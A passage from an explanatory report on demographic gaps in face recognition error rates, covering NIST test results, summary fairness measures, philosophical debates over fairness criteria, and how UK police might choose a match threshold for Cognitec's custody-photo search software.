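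If two photos of the same person from that group also get higher scores, the group will have more false positives and fewer false negatives at the same match threshold. This may partly explain why African Americans had a high false positive rate but a low false negative rate in the mugshot tests.

Critics have argued that NIST's photographs are too good to show what happens in real use. NIST accepts that it can't reproduce every kind of bad image, but replies that the large gaps in false positives show up without them. Bad images could widen or narrow those gaps depending on the algorithm, and NIST says nobody has fully worked this out. Bad images can also add false positives overall. Grother gives the example of a 32-by-24-pixel image that got a high similarity score against a photo of somebody else. A police force that uses street cameras therefore can't assume that its own images will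 produce the same error rates or gaps as NIST's tests.

### How to read the one-to-one table

NIST publishes a table of demographic results with a row for each one-to-one algorithm. The table reports false matches and false non-matches in separate halves, which come from different experiments.

| | False match half | False non-match half |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Two high-quality portraits | A medium-quality airport entry photo and a high-quality portrait |
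| Overall FMR at the match threshold | 0.00003 (3 in 100,000) | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) |
| Groups behind the best and worst rates | 50: five regions of birth, five age groups, two sexes | Regions of birth only |

The two halves of the NIST tests use different match thresholds and different photographs, so small gaps in both halves don't establish that an algorithm has small gaps in both errors at one threshold. Checking a parity criterion that covers both errors requires a test that measures both at the threshold the operator will use, on the same kind of images.

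The table is more useful for checking limits. If NIST sets both thresholds using the same kind of pairs, the one for 0.00001 is stricter. In that case, an operator who uses the stricter threshold on good portraits can expect each group's FMR to be no higher than the value in the table's false match half, because raising a threshold can only remove matches. This reasoning does not apply to ratios, which can rise or fall as the threshold moves.

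Some of the contrast between the two halves also comes from how finely NIST divides people up, because the gap between the best and worst groups tends to be larger among 50 groups than among a handful of regions. The false non-match half may also not show a large gap by age or sex if the regional averages are similar.

Other columns in the false match half compare one characteristic at a time. To compare women with men, for example, NIST divides the women's FMR by the men's in each of the 25 combinations of region and age, then takes the geometric mean of the 25 ratios. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If women's FMR were four times men's in half of the combinations and a quarter of men's in the other half, the column would show a ratio of 1.

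### Condensing many error rates into one number

A table with 50 error rates per algorithm is hard to use, so NIST looked for ways to summarise the gaps. It published its proposals in July 2022 as Interagency Report 8429, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*. The live table now includes five measures of this kind. Suppose four groups have FMRs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 per 100,000:

- The ratio of worst to best is 8 / 1 = 8.
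- The ratio of worst to arithmetic mean is 8 / 3.75 = 2.13.
- The ratio of worst to geometric mean is 8 / 2.83 = 2.83. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 4 × 8 = 64.
- The average distance from the geometric mean is 0.30. To get it, divide each rate by the geometric mean, take the logarithm to base 10, ignore the sign, and average the results. Since 0.30 is the logarithm of 2, the groups are typically a factor of two away from the geometric mean.
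- The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is 0.38.

NIST's table describes the Gini coefficient as the mean absolute difference across all groups, divided by the mean. The standard definition also divides by two, which is needed to keep the result in the range from 0 to 1 that NIST gives:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2*n*²x̄)

Here the *x*s are the groups' error rates, x̄ is their arithmetic mean and *n* is the number of groups. In the example, the differences between the groups add up to 46 when each pair counts twice, so G = 46 / (2 × 16 × 3.75) = 0.38. Some versions multiply this by *n* / (*n* − 1), so that the coefficient is exactly 1 when one group has all the errors. This gives 0.51 for the same four rates. A condition that limits the Gini coefficient therefore has to state the formula.

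All five measures ignore how common the errors are. If every rate in the example fell to a tenth of its value, none of the results would change. The measures can also respond oddly when only one group's rate changes:

| FMRs per 100,000 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.1, 2, 4, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | 8 | 80 | 1 |
| Worst to arithmetic mean | 2.13 | 2.27 | 1 |
| Worst to geometric mean | 2.83 | 5.03 | 1 |
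| Average distance from geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0 |

The second algorithm is as good as the first for three groups and better for the fourth, yet it scores worse on every measure. The third has perfect scores because it is as bad for every group as the first is for its worst-off group.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST knew about the problem with very low rates and favoured the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean. In the four-group example, that ratio nearly doubles when the best group improves. With 50 groups, a tenfold improvement for one group raises it by less than 5%, while the ratio of worst to best can still grow tenfold. But if a test finds no false matches in some group, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

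ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, an international standard on demographic differences in biometrics, requires both this ratio and the Gini coefficient. Even two measures may be too few. Researchers at the testing company Fime and their academic partners found that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition (Sanon, 2026, *Certifying fairness in face recognition*). Anyone who uses a summary measure should read it alongside the worst group's error rate.

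### One-to-one gaps since 2019

In the 2022 results, the worst region's FNMR was almost always between 1 and 2 times the geometric mean. For FMR, the same ratio ranged from just over 6 to more than 300, depending on the algorithm. The contrast between the two error rates was as strong as in 2019.

False non-matches have become rarer overall, so the remaining gaps are smaller in absolute terms. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* reports that the company's FNMR in the June 2023 test was below 0.65% for every demographic group, at an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000. The gap between any two groups would therefore be less than 0.65 percentage points.

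Age is still a problem when years have passed between the two photos. Grother reports a test in which Clearview AI's February 2024 algorithm searched a database using photos taken ten years after the ones it contained. The algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had been young teenagers in the database photo. It did best on people between 30 and 60. Ageing affected some other algorithms much less.

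Grother shows how far a group's false match rate (FMR) can be from the average, using an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. The match threshold was meant to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

| Pairs of strangers from the same group | FMR |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

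The FMR for the older Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the young Polish men. Even the men's rate is about twice the overall figure of 1 in 33,000, so that figure must include other pairs that falsely match much less often. A buyer who knew only the overall figure would have underestimated the risk for all three groups.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a small gap either. Grother's example is an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020, when it was the most accurate. At the same nominal setting, its FMR reached about 1 in 150 for women over 65 from one country.

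NIST says that some developers have addressed the differences between groups since 2019. In September 2022, Idemia announced near-identical false match rates across groups and the fairest results among the 100 most accurate algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. But in December 2025, NIST said that the leading algorithms, though very accurate, generally still distributed errors unevenly. The groups with more false positives were mostly the same as in 2019: Asian and African people, women, the old and the very young. The September 2026 update changed the order of the leading algorithms, but the demographic disparities persisted, according to the headline of Singal (2026), *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

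These figures don't establish a trend for the typical algorithm, because the 2019 factors compare groups with one another, the 2022 figures compare the worst group with an average, and the Innovatrics and CloudWalk examples each cover a single algorithm. They support the narrower conclusion that small gaps in false matches are achievable, but that a buyer can't assume a given algorithm has them.

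### What happens in a database search

At an FMR of 1 in 200, a false match is more likely in a database search, which makes many comparisons, than at a passport gate, where an impostor gets only one.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* extends the formula for a whole database to one that contains several groups. For a person from group *i*, the approximate chance of a false positive is

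FPIRᵢ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ × *n*ⱼ

where *n*ⱼ is the number of people from group *j* in the database and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people from groups *i* and *j* falsely match. The formula holds as long as the result is well below 1. Multiplying it by the number of searches for people from group *i* who are not in the database gives the expected number of false positives for that group.

NIST illustrates this with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and women and men never match each other. The formula gives an FPIR of 20% for women (18% without the approximation) and 0.8% for men, even though the database has four times as many men.

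The mix of women and men in the database can shrink or enlarge a one-to-one gap. In this search, the gap falls from a factor of 100 to about 23 because the database holds fewer women than men. If it held 80,000 women and 20,000 men, the FPIR would be 55% for women and 0.2% for men, a factor of 275.

A smaller database narrows the difference between the groups but leaves the ratio nearly unchanged. With 2,000 women and 8,000 men, the FPIR would be about 2% for women and 0.08% for men, a difference of about 2 percentage points, compared with 17 in the database ten times as large. A gap that goes unnoticed on a small watchlist can therefore become serious when the police add more names.

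The risk of a false match depends on who is in the database because face recognition systems are more likely to confuse people who look alike. NIST notes that false match rates in fingerprint and iris systems are widely thought not to depend on demographic group. If that is right, adding people from one group to the database raises everyone's chance of a false match equally. With faces, most of the extra risk falls on people who resemble those added. False matches between groups still occur, and NIST found a significant number between young men and young women aged 12 to 20.

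NIST also measures database searches directly. Its current test compares application portraits against a database of border photos of about 350,000 people. NIST reports results for eight groups: women and men from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. For each algorithm, it sets the match threshold so that the FPIR for Eastern European women is 0.2%.

In slides from December 2025, NIST gives three examples without naming the algorithms. In one, the FPIR for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. At the chosen threshold, about two in five searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a false match. In another, the FPIR for West African women was about 19 times that for Eastern European women. In the third, no group's FPIR was more than 3 times that for Eastern European women.

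Part of these gaps comes from the makeup of the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each FPIR by the number of people from the same group gives what NIST calls the implied FMR, a rough estimate of how often an algorithm wrongly matches two people from that group. By this estimate, the factor of 200 for East Asian women falls to about 60, while the factor of 19 for West African women rises to about 50. The two results therefore reflect similar weaknesses in the algorithms, although the original factors differed about tenfold. NIST warns that its FPIR table is good for comparing algorithms on this database but does not predict the gaps on another one.

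The formula also fails for some algorithms. Most search software compares the new image with every face in the database and sorts the scores. A significant minority either adjusts each score using the other scores from the same search, or organises the database into an index or graph and makes only some of the comparisons. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays about the same however large the database grows, and the gaps between groups shrink as well.

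A large one-to-one gap is therefore a reason to test the search software, but it can't replace the test. The best search algorithms in 2019 already had no detectable gap in false positives. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its latest algorithm ranked first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with 12 million people in the database, and was in the "top tier" for fairness in FPIR.

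When investigators search without a match threshold, the FPIR is 100% for every group, so Grother and colleagues call differences in the algorithm's false positives immaterial. The result then depends on whether the people reviewing the candidates reject the wrong ones. Research they cite found that reviewers are often inaccurate, and that their error rates depend on their own race and sex as well as those of the people in the photos.

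## Choosing which errors to limit, and replacing equality with limits

An institution that can't have equality on every measure has to decide which errors matter most for the use it has in mind. It can do this before it has a product to test, in four steps:

1. List every way the system can be wrong, and the people each error harms.
2. Judge how bad each harm is, and whether anyone can put it right in time.
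3. Find the measure that tracks each harm.
4. Rank the measures, and put the ranking in writing before anyone sees test results.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because two measures can count the same errors as shares of different things. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, compare the share of prisoners who are innocent with the share of innocent people who are in prison. The first can be alarmingly high even when the second is tiny. Precision and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) differ in the same way. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the precision, while a passer-by wondering how likely she is to trigger one needs the FPIR.

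The ranking has to come before the results, because anyone who picks the measure after the test can often get the verdict they want. The COMPAS dispute showed that different measures can support opposite verdicts on the same system.

### Four uses of the same software

The harm an error causes depends on how the system is used. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that when police scan a crowd for people with outstanding warrants, a false positive can lead to an unjustified arrest. When a government uses face recognition to check whether someone is complying with visa requirements, the danger is a false negative, which looks like a breach and could lead to deportation.

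The table applies the steps to four uses. The rankings are judgements, and an institution with different priorities could defend different ones.

| Use | Harm from a false positive | Harm from a false negative | Rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocking | Someone else reads the owner's messages, which nobody can undo | The owner types a passcode | Ceiling on the false match rate (FMR) |
| Passport gate | Someone enters on another person's passport, and probably nobody notices | An officer checks the traveller by hand | Ceiling on the FMR |
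| Live police watchlist | Officers stop, and may search or arrest, a passer-by | A wanted person walks past, though police may get another chance | Ceiling on the FPIR, then a floor on precision |
| Search after a crime | Investigators suspect an innocent person, perhaps for months | The crime may go unsolved | Floor on the precision of identifications after human review |

Phones and passport gates share the first criterion but differ on the second. A phone owner who is falsely rejected has the nuisance of typing a passcode. At a gate, members of a group with a high false non-match rate (FNMR) would be pulled aside in public on trip after trip, so a ceiling on each group's FNMR matters more there. In both uses, the false match rate (FMR) should be measured on pairs of similar people. An impostor will look for a passport with a photo that looks like him, and the people with the most opportunity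 to pick up a phone include the owner's relatives.

For a live watchlist, the ranking of errors depends on who is on the list. If the list holds missing children, failing to recognize one may be far worse than a short conversation with the wrong person, so a minimum true positive identification rate (TPIR) should come first. Axon's board had both missing people and wanted people in mind, so it would have needed two rankings.

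A limit on the false positive identification rate (FPIR) doesn't help when searches have no match threshold, because every search returns candidates. The harm comes when an investigator chooses the wrong candidate, so errors have to be measured by testing the software and its human reviewers together, not the software alone.

### Does unequal performance make a system unfair?

The ranking concerns how much harm each error does. Philosophers have also asked whether inequality on a given measure makes a system unfair in itself.

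Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates do not. He starts from the decision that a prediction informs. Let *a* be the cost of wrongly stopping someone instead of leaving them alone, and *b* the cost of missing someone instead of stopping them. Stopping a person is then worthwhile if the probability that they are wanted exceeds

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The cutoff is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Long holds that a fair procedure weighs the errors the same way for everyone they harm equally, which requires a single cutoff and calibrated scores. If a given score meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, a judge who detained both groups at that score would be detaining Black defendants on weaker evidence.

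Long then describes a lecturer grading papers from two sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 20% of the Bs she gives are wrong (2 of 10 in Section 1 and 4 of 20 in Section 2). So in Section 1, 10% of the students who deserved an A got a B (2 of 20), compared with 40% in Section 2 (4 of 10).

One of the four, Filbert, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the lecturer would have graded his paper the same way there. Without such a reason, he has no complaint about his section, and so it was not unfair to him. Equalising the rates would require grading one section more leniently or the other more harshly, which nobody thinks fair.

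This argument is weaker when applied to the gaps that NIST found. Filbert's paper would have got the same grade in either section, but face recognition software often gives two strangers from one group a higher similarity score than two strangers from another. A passer-by from the first group therefore has a reason to want the software to handle her face as it handles other people's. Long's view is stronger in the earlier example of groups C and D, which had equal error rates but unequal precision. Officers who respond to every alert in the same way stop people from group C on weaker evidence.

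Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and rejects ten of the eleven criteria he considers. In his example, everyone gets a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
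| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The figures hold if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. The base rates are equal, no better algorithm is possible, and nobody has suffered for being in one room or the other. Room B simply has more borderline coins. Yet the algorithm fails every criterion except calibration, so Hedden concludes that none of the criteria it fails is necessary for fairness. He allows that failing one may still be evidence of unfairness, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

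In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues reply that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most algorithms assess a person using data about other people. They consider this wrong unless something justifies it, and the justification may require that errors fall proportionately on different groups. They don't claim to know which criterion would ensure that, only that the coin example doesn't rule one out. But Hedden also imagines a case that answers this objection, in which ordinary predictions, such as who will default on a loan, replace the coins and people are still assigned to rooms at random. Those predictions can use other people's data, yet the room assignments still don't seem to make anyone's treatment unfair.

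Lazar and Stone offer a better reply for face recognition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Nobody can predict a coin toss better than by reading the bias on the coin's label. But two photos either show the same person or they don't, and some algorithms in NIST's tests had no detectable gap in false positives, so large gaps are not inevitable.

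Calibration has its critics too. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that it depends on who uses the score and who suffers from its errors. They count a practice as discriminatory if, among other things, it makes one social group worse off than another, and they compare two cases:

- Ann and Bob use a film recommender and watch anything with a score above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob sits through films he was unlikely to enjoy and skips others he would probably have liked. This is discrimination, and equal error rates would not cure it. If Bob's bad choices had a 10% chance of pleasing him and Ann's had 40%, each mistake would cost him four times as much on average.
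- A judge uses a high-risk label to decide on parole. The harm falls on prisoners who would not have reoffended but stay in prison anyway. If the judge makes this mistake equally often for such men and such women, neither sex is worse off, even if the label is more reliable for one than the other.

The judge's case depends on averaging the harm only over prisoners who would not have reoffended. If the harm were averaged over all prisoners, it would differ between the sexes if their base rates differed, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge. This hardly matters for a police watchlist, because almost no one who walks past is on it. Police use the software and passers-by suffer the false alerts, so the case resembles the judge's, which is a reason to compare FPIRs. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari reach a principle with a similar implication, that people who are alike in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should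 have the same prospects of benefit or harm.

Long and Hedden both value calibration because it makes a score equally good evidence about people from different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A score may be calibrated for Black and white people but not for the young and the old. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group that contains just the people it got wrong. Hu argues that other group criteria have the same problem. For example, precision of 72% for group D doesn't settle how far an officer should trust an alert about a young woman in that group. Whoever writes a condition therefore has to justify which groups it covers as well as which measure it uses.

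### Why limits escape the theorems

The impossibility theorems apply when a condition requires several measures to be equal. One response is to use a weaker criterion, such as Spanning, which Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Spanning follows from calibration but is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. A simpler response is to replace the equalities in the deployment condition with limits that every group's results must meet.

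Suppose the condition requires a TPIR of at least 85%, an FPIR of at most 1 in 10,000 and precision of at least 50%. A system has a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of 1 in 20,000 in both groups, and a million people from each group walk past it. As before, 1 in 10,000 people in group C is on the watchlist, and 1 in 2,000 in group D.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 89 | 445 |
| False alerts | 50 | 50 |
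| Precision | 64% | 90% |

Both groups meet all three limits. Their precision still differs, as it must by Chouldechova's identity, but the condition no longer requires it to be equal.

As both kinds of error shrink towards zero, precision rises towards 100% in any group with someone on the list. An accurate enough system can therefore meet any set of limits that doesn't require perfection. If a system doesn't meet the limits, the institution can wait for a better one, but it might never get a system that is equal on every measure.

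Mittelstadt and colleagues call floors of this kind minimum rate constraints. They tested the constraints on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. When they required men and women to get positive predictions equally often, women's rate rose and men's fell. Requiring a minimum rate for each sex instead let them raise women's rate to the men's level without lowering the men's. This lowered overall accuracy, and they ran the demonstration on training data, where the pattern is clearer than on new cases.

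A floor on one measure can make another error more common. Mittelstadt and colleagues are willing to accept more false positives in cancer screening so that doctors catch more cancers. A police force could also reach a TPIR floor by lowering the match threshold, but this would cause more false alerts for passers-by. The condition therefore also needs a ceiling on false alerts.

### Turning a precision floor into an error ceiling

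Precision is harder to test than the error rates because a test with volunteers doesn't reproduce the share of listed people on a real street. An institution can instead assume a base rate and calculate the highest FPIR that meets its precision floor.

Take a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a TPIR of 89% and a precision floor of 50%. Of a million passers-by, 100 are on the list and 89 of them set off an alert. For at least half of all alerts to be right, there can be no more than 89 false ones among the other 999,900 people:

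89 / 999,900 ≈ 0.0089%

That is about 1 in 11,000. Chouldechova's identity gives the same result. A floor of 75% would lower the ceiling to about 0.003%, and a floor of 90% to about 0.001%.

The College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000 is about eleven times as lax as the ceiling for 50%. At this base rate and TPIR, a system that only just met it would raise about 1,000 false alerts for 89 correct ones, giving precision of 8%. Long's formula helps to judge whether that is acceptable. If a wrongful stop is as bad as a miss, no officer should stop someone on less than a 50% chance. (Precision is an average, so even at 50% some alerts will be weaker than that.)

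The FPIR ceiling rises with the base rate. For group D, where five times as many people are on the list, a 50% floor on precision allows an FPIR of about 0.045%. But if police applied that ceiling, innocent people in group D could face five times the risk of a false match as those in group C. Using the stricter ceiling of 0.0089% for both groups avoids this. With a TPIR of 89%, precision would then be at least 50% for group C and 83% for group D.

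Base rates also change from street to street. If 1 in 20,000 passers-by is on the list, the ceiling for 50% precision halves. If nobody from a group is on the list, every alert about that group is false, and no ceiling above zero can guarantee the minimum precision. The condition should therefore state the base rate it assumes, and the police should check precision again once the system is in use.

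### How a ratio rule can favour the worse system

Many proposals for equal performance limit the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates. Consider two invented systems for passport gates, K and L, with these FMRs per 100,000:

| | Group E | Group F | Group G | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System K | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| System L | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

System L is better than K for every group, but a rule that allows ratios of up to 5 admits K and excludes L. Comparing the worst group with the geometric mean, as NIST favours, also ranks K ahead of L, with ratios of 1.8 and 3.4. A ceiling of 5 per 100,000 for each group admits L and excludes K, which exceeds the ceiling for group G.

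The maker of L could satisfy the ratio rule by making the software worse for group E. Raising that group's FMR from 0.1 to 0.4 would bring the ratio down to 5. An impostor using a passport from someone in group E would be four times as likely to be accepted, and groups F and G would gain nothing.

This is another case of levelling down, which Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can first relabel some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much, they can still close the gap by relabelling white patients as low risk, which leaves more cancers untreated and helps no Black patients.

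Developers may unintentionally narrow a gap by reducing the better-off group's rates. They usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality rule, and changing borderline predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed gaps partly in this way. Readers can't see this in reports that give only the size of the gap.

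Someone who values equality for its own sake may accept levelling down. Levelling down can also be used temporarily to apply pressure. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause. Refusing to use system L until its maker narrows the gap could work similarly. That might be worthwhile if the maker can narrow it soon, but not if travellers have to use system K in the meantime.

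### Why keep a ratio rule as well

Limits alone allow very large gaps between groups. Under a ceiling of 5 per 100,000, a system can have an FMR of 0.05 per 100,000 for one group and 5 per 100,000 for another. The worse-off group's rate is within the limit, but its members can still complain that they bear nearly all the errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes complaints about how people fare compared with others from complaints that they fare worse than they should, and a limit addresses only the second kind.

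Long rejects equal false positive rates as a standard of fairness but accepts that they can matter indirectly. Each wrongful detention may do more damage in a community that already suffers many, and outsiders may draw harmful conclusions about a group whose members the police often detain. A large gap in false positive rates can also indicate a fixable problem, such as training data with too few people from one group. Although Mittelstadt and colleagues object to enforcing parity, they regard measures of it as useful warnings.

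A ratio rule can serve this purpose without excluding the better system. If system L meets every limit but exceeds the permitted ratio, the buyer can use it and require its maker to investigate the gap. Only improvements for the worse-off groups should count as a remedy. To reach a ratio of 5, the maker of L would have to cut the FMRs of groups F and G to 0.5 per 100,000 and leave group E's at 0.1. The buyer should also check that the gap is real before demanding a fix, because a ratio can vary widely when a test finds few errors in a group.

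## Choosing the match threshold: the UK Police National Database

The Police National Database pools records from forces across the UK, including about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police search these photographs for unknown suspects around 25,000 times a month with Cognitec's software, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its independent testing. The match threshold controls which candidates an officer sees.

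In September 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold because the software made more mistakes about some groups than others. A month later they reversed the change. The test results the Home Office released in December 2025 let us work through the decision the chiefs faced.

### The test of Cognitec's software

The National Physical Laboratory used the same 401 volunteers as in its Corsight evaluation. They included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. The remaining 24 described themselves as mixed or other, and the laboratory gives no separate results for them.

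The testers built a database from about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men, and added a custody-style portrait of each volunteer. They then searched it with other pictures of the volunteers: more portraits, phone and camera photos taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies. This gave 3,513 mated searches. For another 3,914 searches, they left the volunteer's own portrait out of the database, so any match was false. Most of the pictures were sharp and showed the whole face, which police cannot expect of images from a street camera.

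The table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and false positive identification rate (FPIR) at three thresholds. A mated search counts as a success if the right person is one of the top two candidates.

| | TPIR at 0.90 | FPIR at 0.90 | TPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 2.7% |
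| Asian | 97.9% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| White | 91.3% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software produces no false positives in any group, but it misses 13% of the Black people it should find, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people. At 0.80 it finds nearly everyone, and the gap between groups is now in false positives. These occur in 1 of 2,500 non-mated searches for white people, 1 of 25 for Asian people and 1 of 18 for Black people.

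Black people fare worst at both settings, but the errors at each affect mainly different people. At 0.90, the software misses Black men most often, while at 0.80, almost all the false positives for Black people involve women. The difference in false positives is statistically significant, but the difference in misses falls just short of significance in the laboratory's test, so it could be due to chance.

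### Which setting meets which criterion

The next table applies some possible criteria to these results. The tolerances and limits are invented. The first four rows treat Asian, Black and white people as the groups, and the last also requires a result for Black women.

| Criterion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPIRs within 3 points of each other | No (11.0) | Yes (2.4) | Yes (0.7) |
| FPIRs within 1 point of each other | Yes (0) | Yes (0.6) | No (5.5) |
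| TPIR of at least 95% for every group | No | Yes | Yes |
| FPIR of at most 1% for every group | Yes | Yes | No |
| FPIR of at most 1%, Black women included | Yes | No | No |

Someone who cared only about equal false positives across demographic groups would choose a threshold of 0.90, while someone who cared only about equal detection would choose 0.80. Either person could truthfully report that the software performs equally well across groups.

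A threshold of 0.85 is an attractive compromise. Compared with 0.80, it removes more than nine-tenths of the false positives and lowers the overall TPIR by only 1.6 points. Compared with 0.90, it finds another 10 in every 100 Black people who are in the database. The laboratory judged that the differences in FPIR at 0.85 were not statistically significant, which is one way a system can count as equitable under its definition. But 0.85 fails the last criterion in the table, because Black women have an FPIR of 1.2%. Whether it is acceptable therefore depends on whether the condition covers combinations of race and sex.

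A ratio rule would be little use here. At 0.80, the FPIR for Black people is about 140 times the rate for white people, but the white rate is so low that its standard error is as large as the rate itself. At the other two settings the white rate is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

### From the test to the real database

These figures do not transfer directly to the Police National Database, which has more than a hundred times as many images as the laboratory's database. If each additional image carried the same small risk of a false match, an FPIR of 0.2% would rise to about 19%.

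That is only a rough guide, partly because the real database contains a different mix of people. Among the six groups in the test, white men made up 69% of those arrested from 2020 to 2022 and Black women 1%, according to figures the laboratory cites. If the custody photographs have a similar mix, the real database adds far more white faces than faces of Black women. The FPIR for white people would then rise by a larger factor than the FPIR for Black women, and the ratio between them would narrow, although both rates would be higher than in the test.

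Poor images lower the scores of correct matches, so a threshold of 0.90 would probably miss more than the 8% of people it missed in the test. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but a bigger database is a reason to raise it, so the police face a harder trade-off than the table shows.

### A separate threshold for each group

Could the police do better by using different thresholds for different groups? Suppose they want the FPIR to be at most 0.5% for each combination of ethnicity and sex. For each group they choose the lowest of the three thresholds that achieves this.

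| | Threshold | TPIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.85 | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 0.85 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Black women | 0.90 | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 0.80 | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 0.80 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 0.80 | 98.8% | 0.0% |

If the police had to use one of these thresholds for everybody, only 0.90 would meet the limit, and the TPIR for Black men would be 83.0%. Separate thresholds raise it to 98.9% and help every other group except Black women. Black women would probably gain from a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90, but at 0.85 they already have a lower TPIR and a higher FPIR than any other group in the table. The software tells Black women apart less well than it does people in the other groups, and separate thresholds can't make up for that.

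The table also shows why a single threshold for all Black people would be a mistake. It would have to be high enough to protect Black women from false matches, and it would then miss many Black men for no benefit.

Separate thresholds for each group would be hard to apply because the police don't know who the person in the picture is. An operator would have to guess the person's ethnicity and sex, sometimes from a blurred image. If the operator mistook a Black woman for a Black man, the search would run at 0.80, where Black women have an FPIR of 9.9%. The software could instead choose the threshold from each candidate's recorded ethnicity and sex. This avoids the guess but still requires a rule for people of mixed ethnicity, for whom there are no results. The six thresholds are also based on groups of only 45 to 86 volunteers, so they might not work as well in a second test.

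Thresholds that depend on the candidate's race and sex also face a more basic legal objection. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids public bodies from treating a person less favourably because of race or sex, and a good purpose is generally no defence. Under such thresholds, a white man whose photo scored 0.82 against the suspect's picture would go on the list, while a Black woman with the same score would not. He could argue that the police were investigating him because of his race and sex. A single threshold can also put some groups at a disadvantage, but the law treats that as indirect discrimination, which the police can defend by showing that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The police could avoid the problem by buying better software.

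### Who a false positive harms

In a search after a crime, a false positive puts people in the database at risk, not the person in the picture. But the FPIR is a rate for the people searched for, so it doesn't directly measure that risk.

The laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top candidate in non-mated searches. Most false candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the picture, so each group's share of them depends heavily on whom the police look for. With equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests, their share fell to 9%.

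| | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
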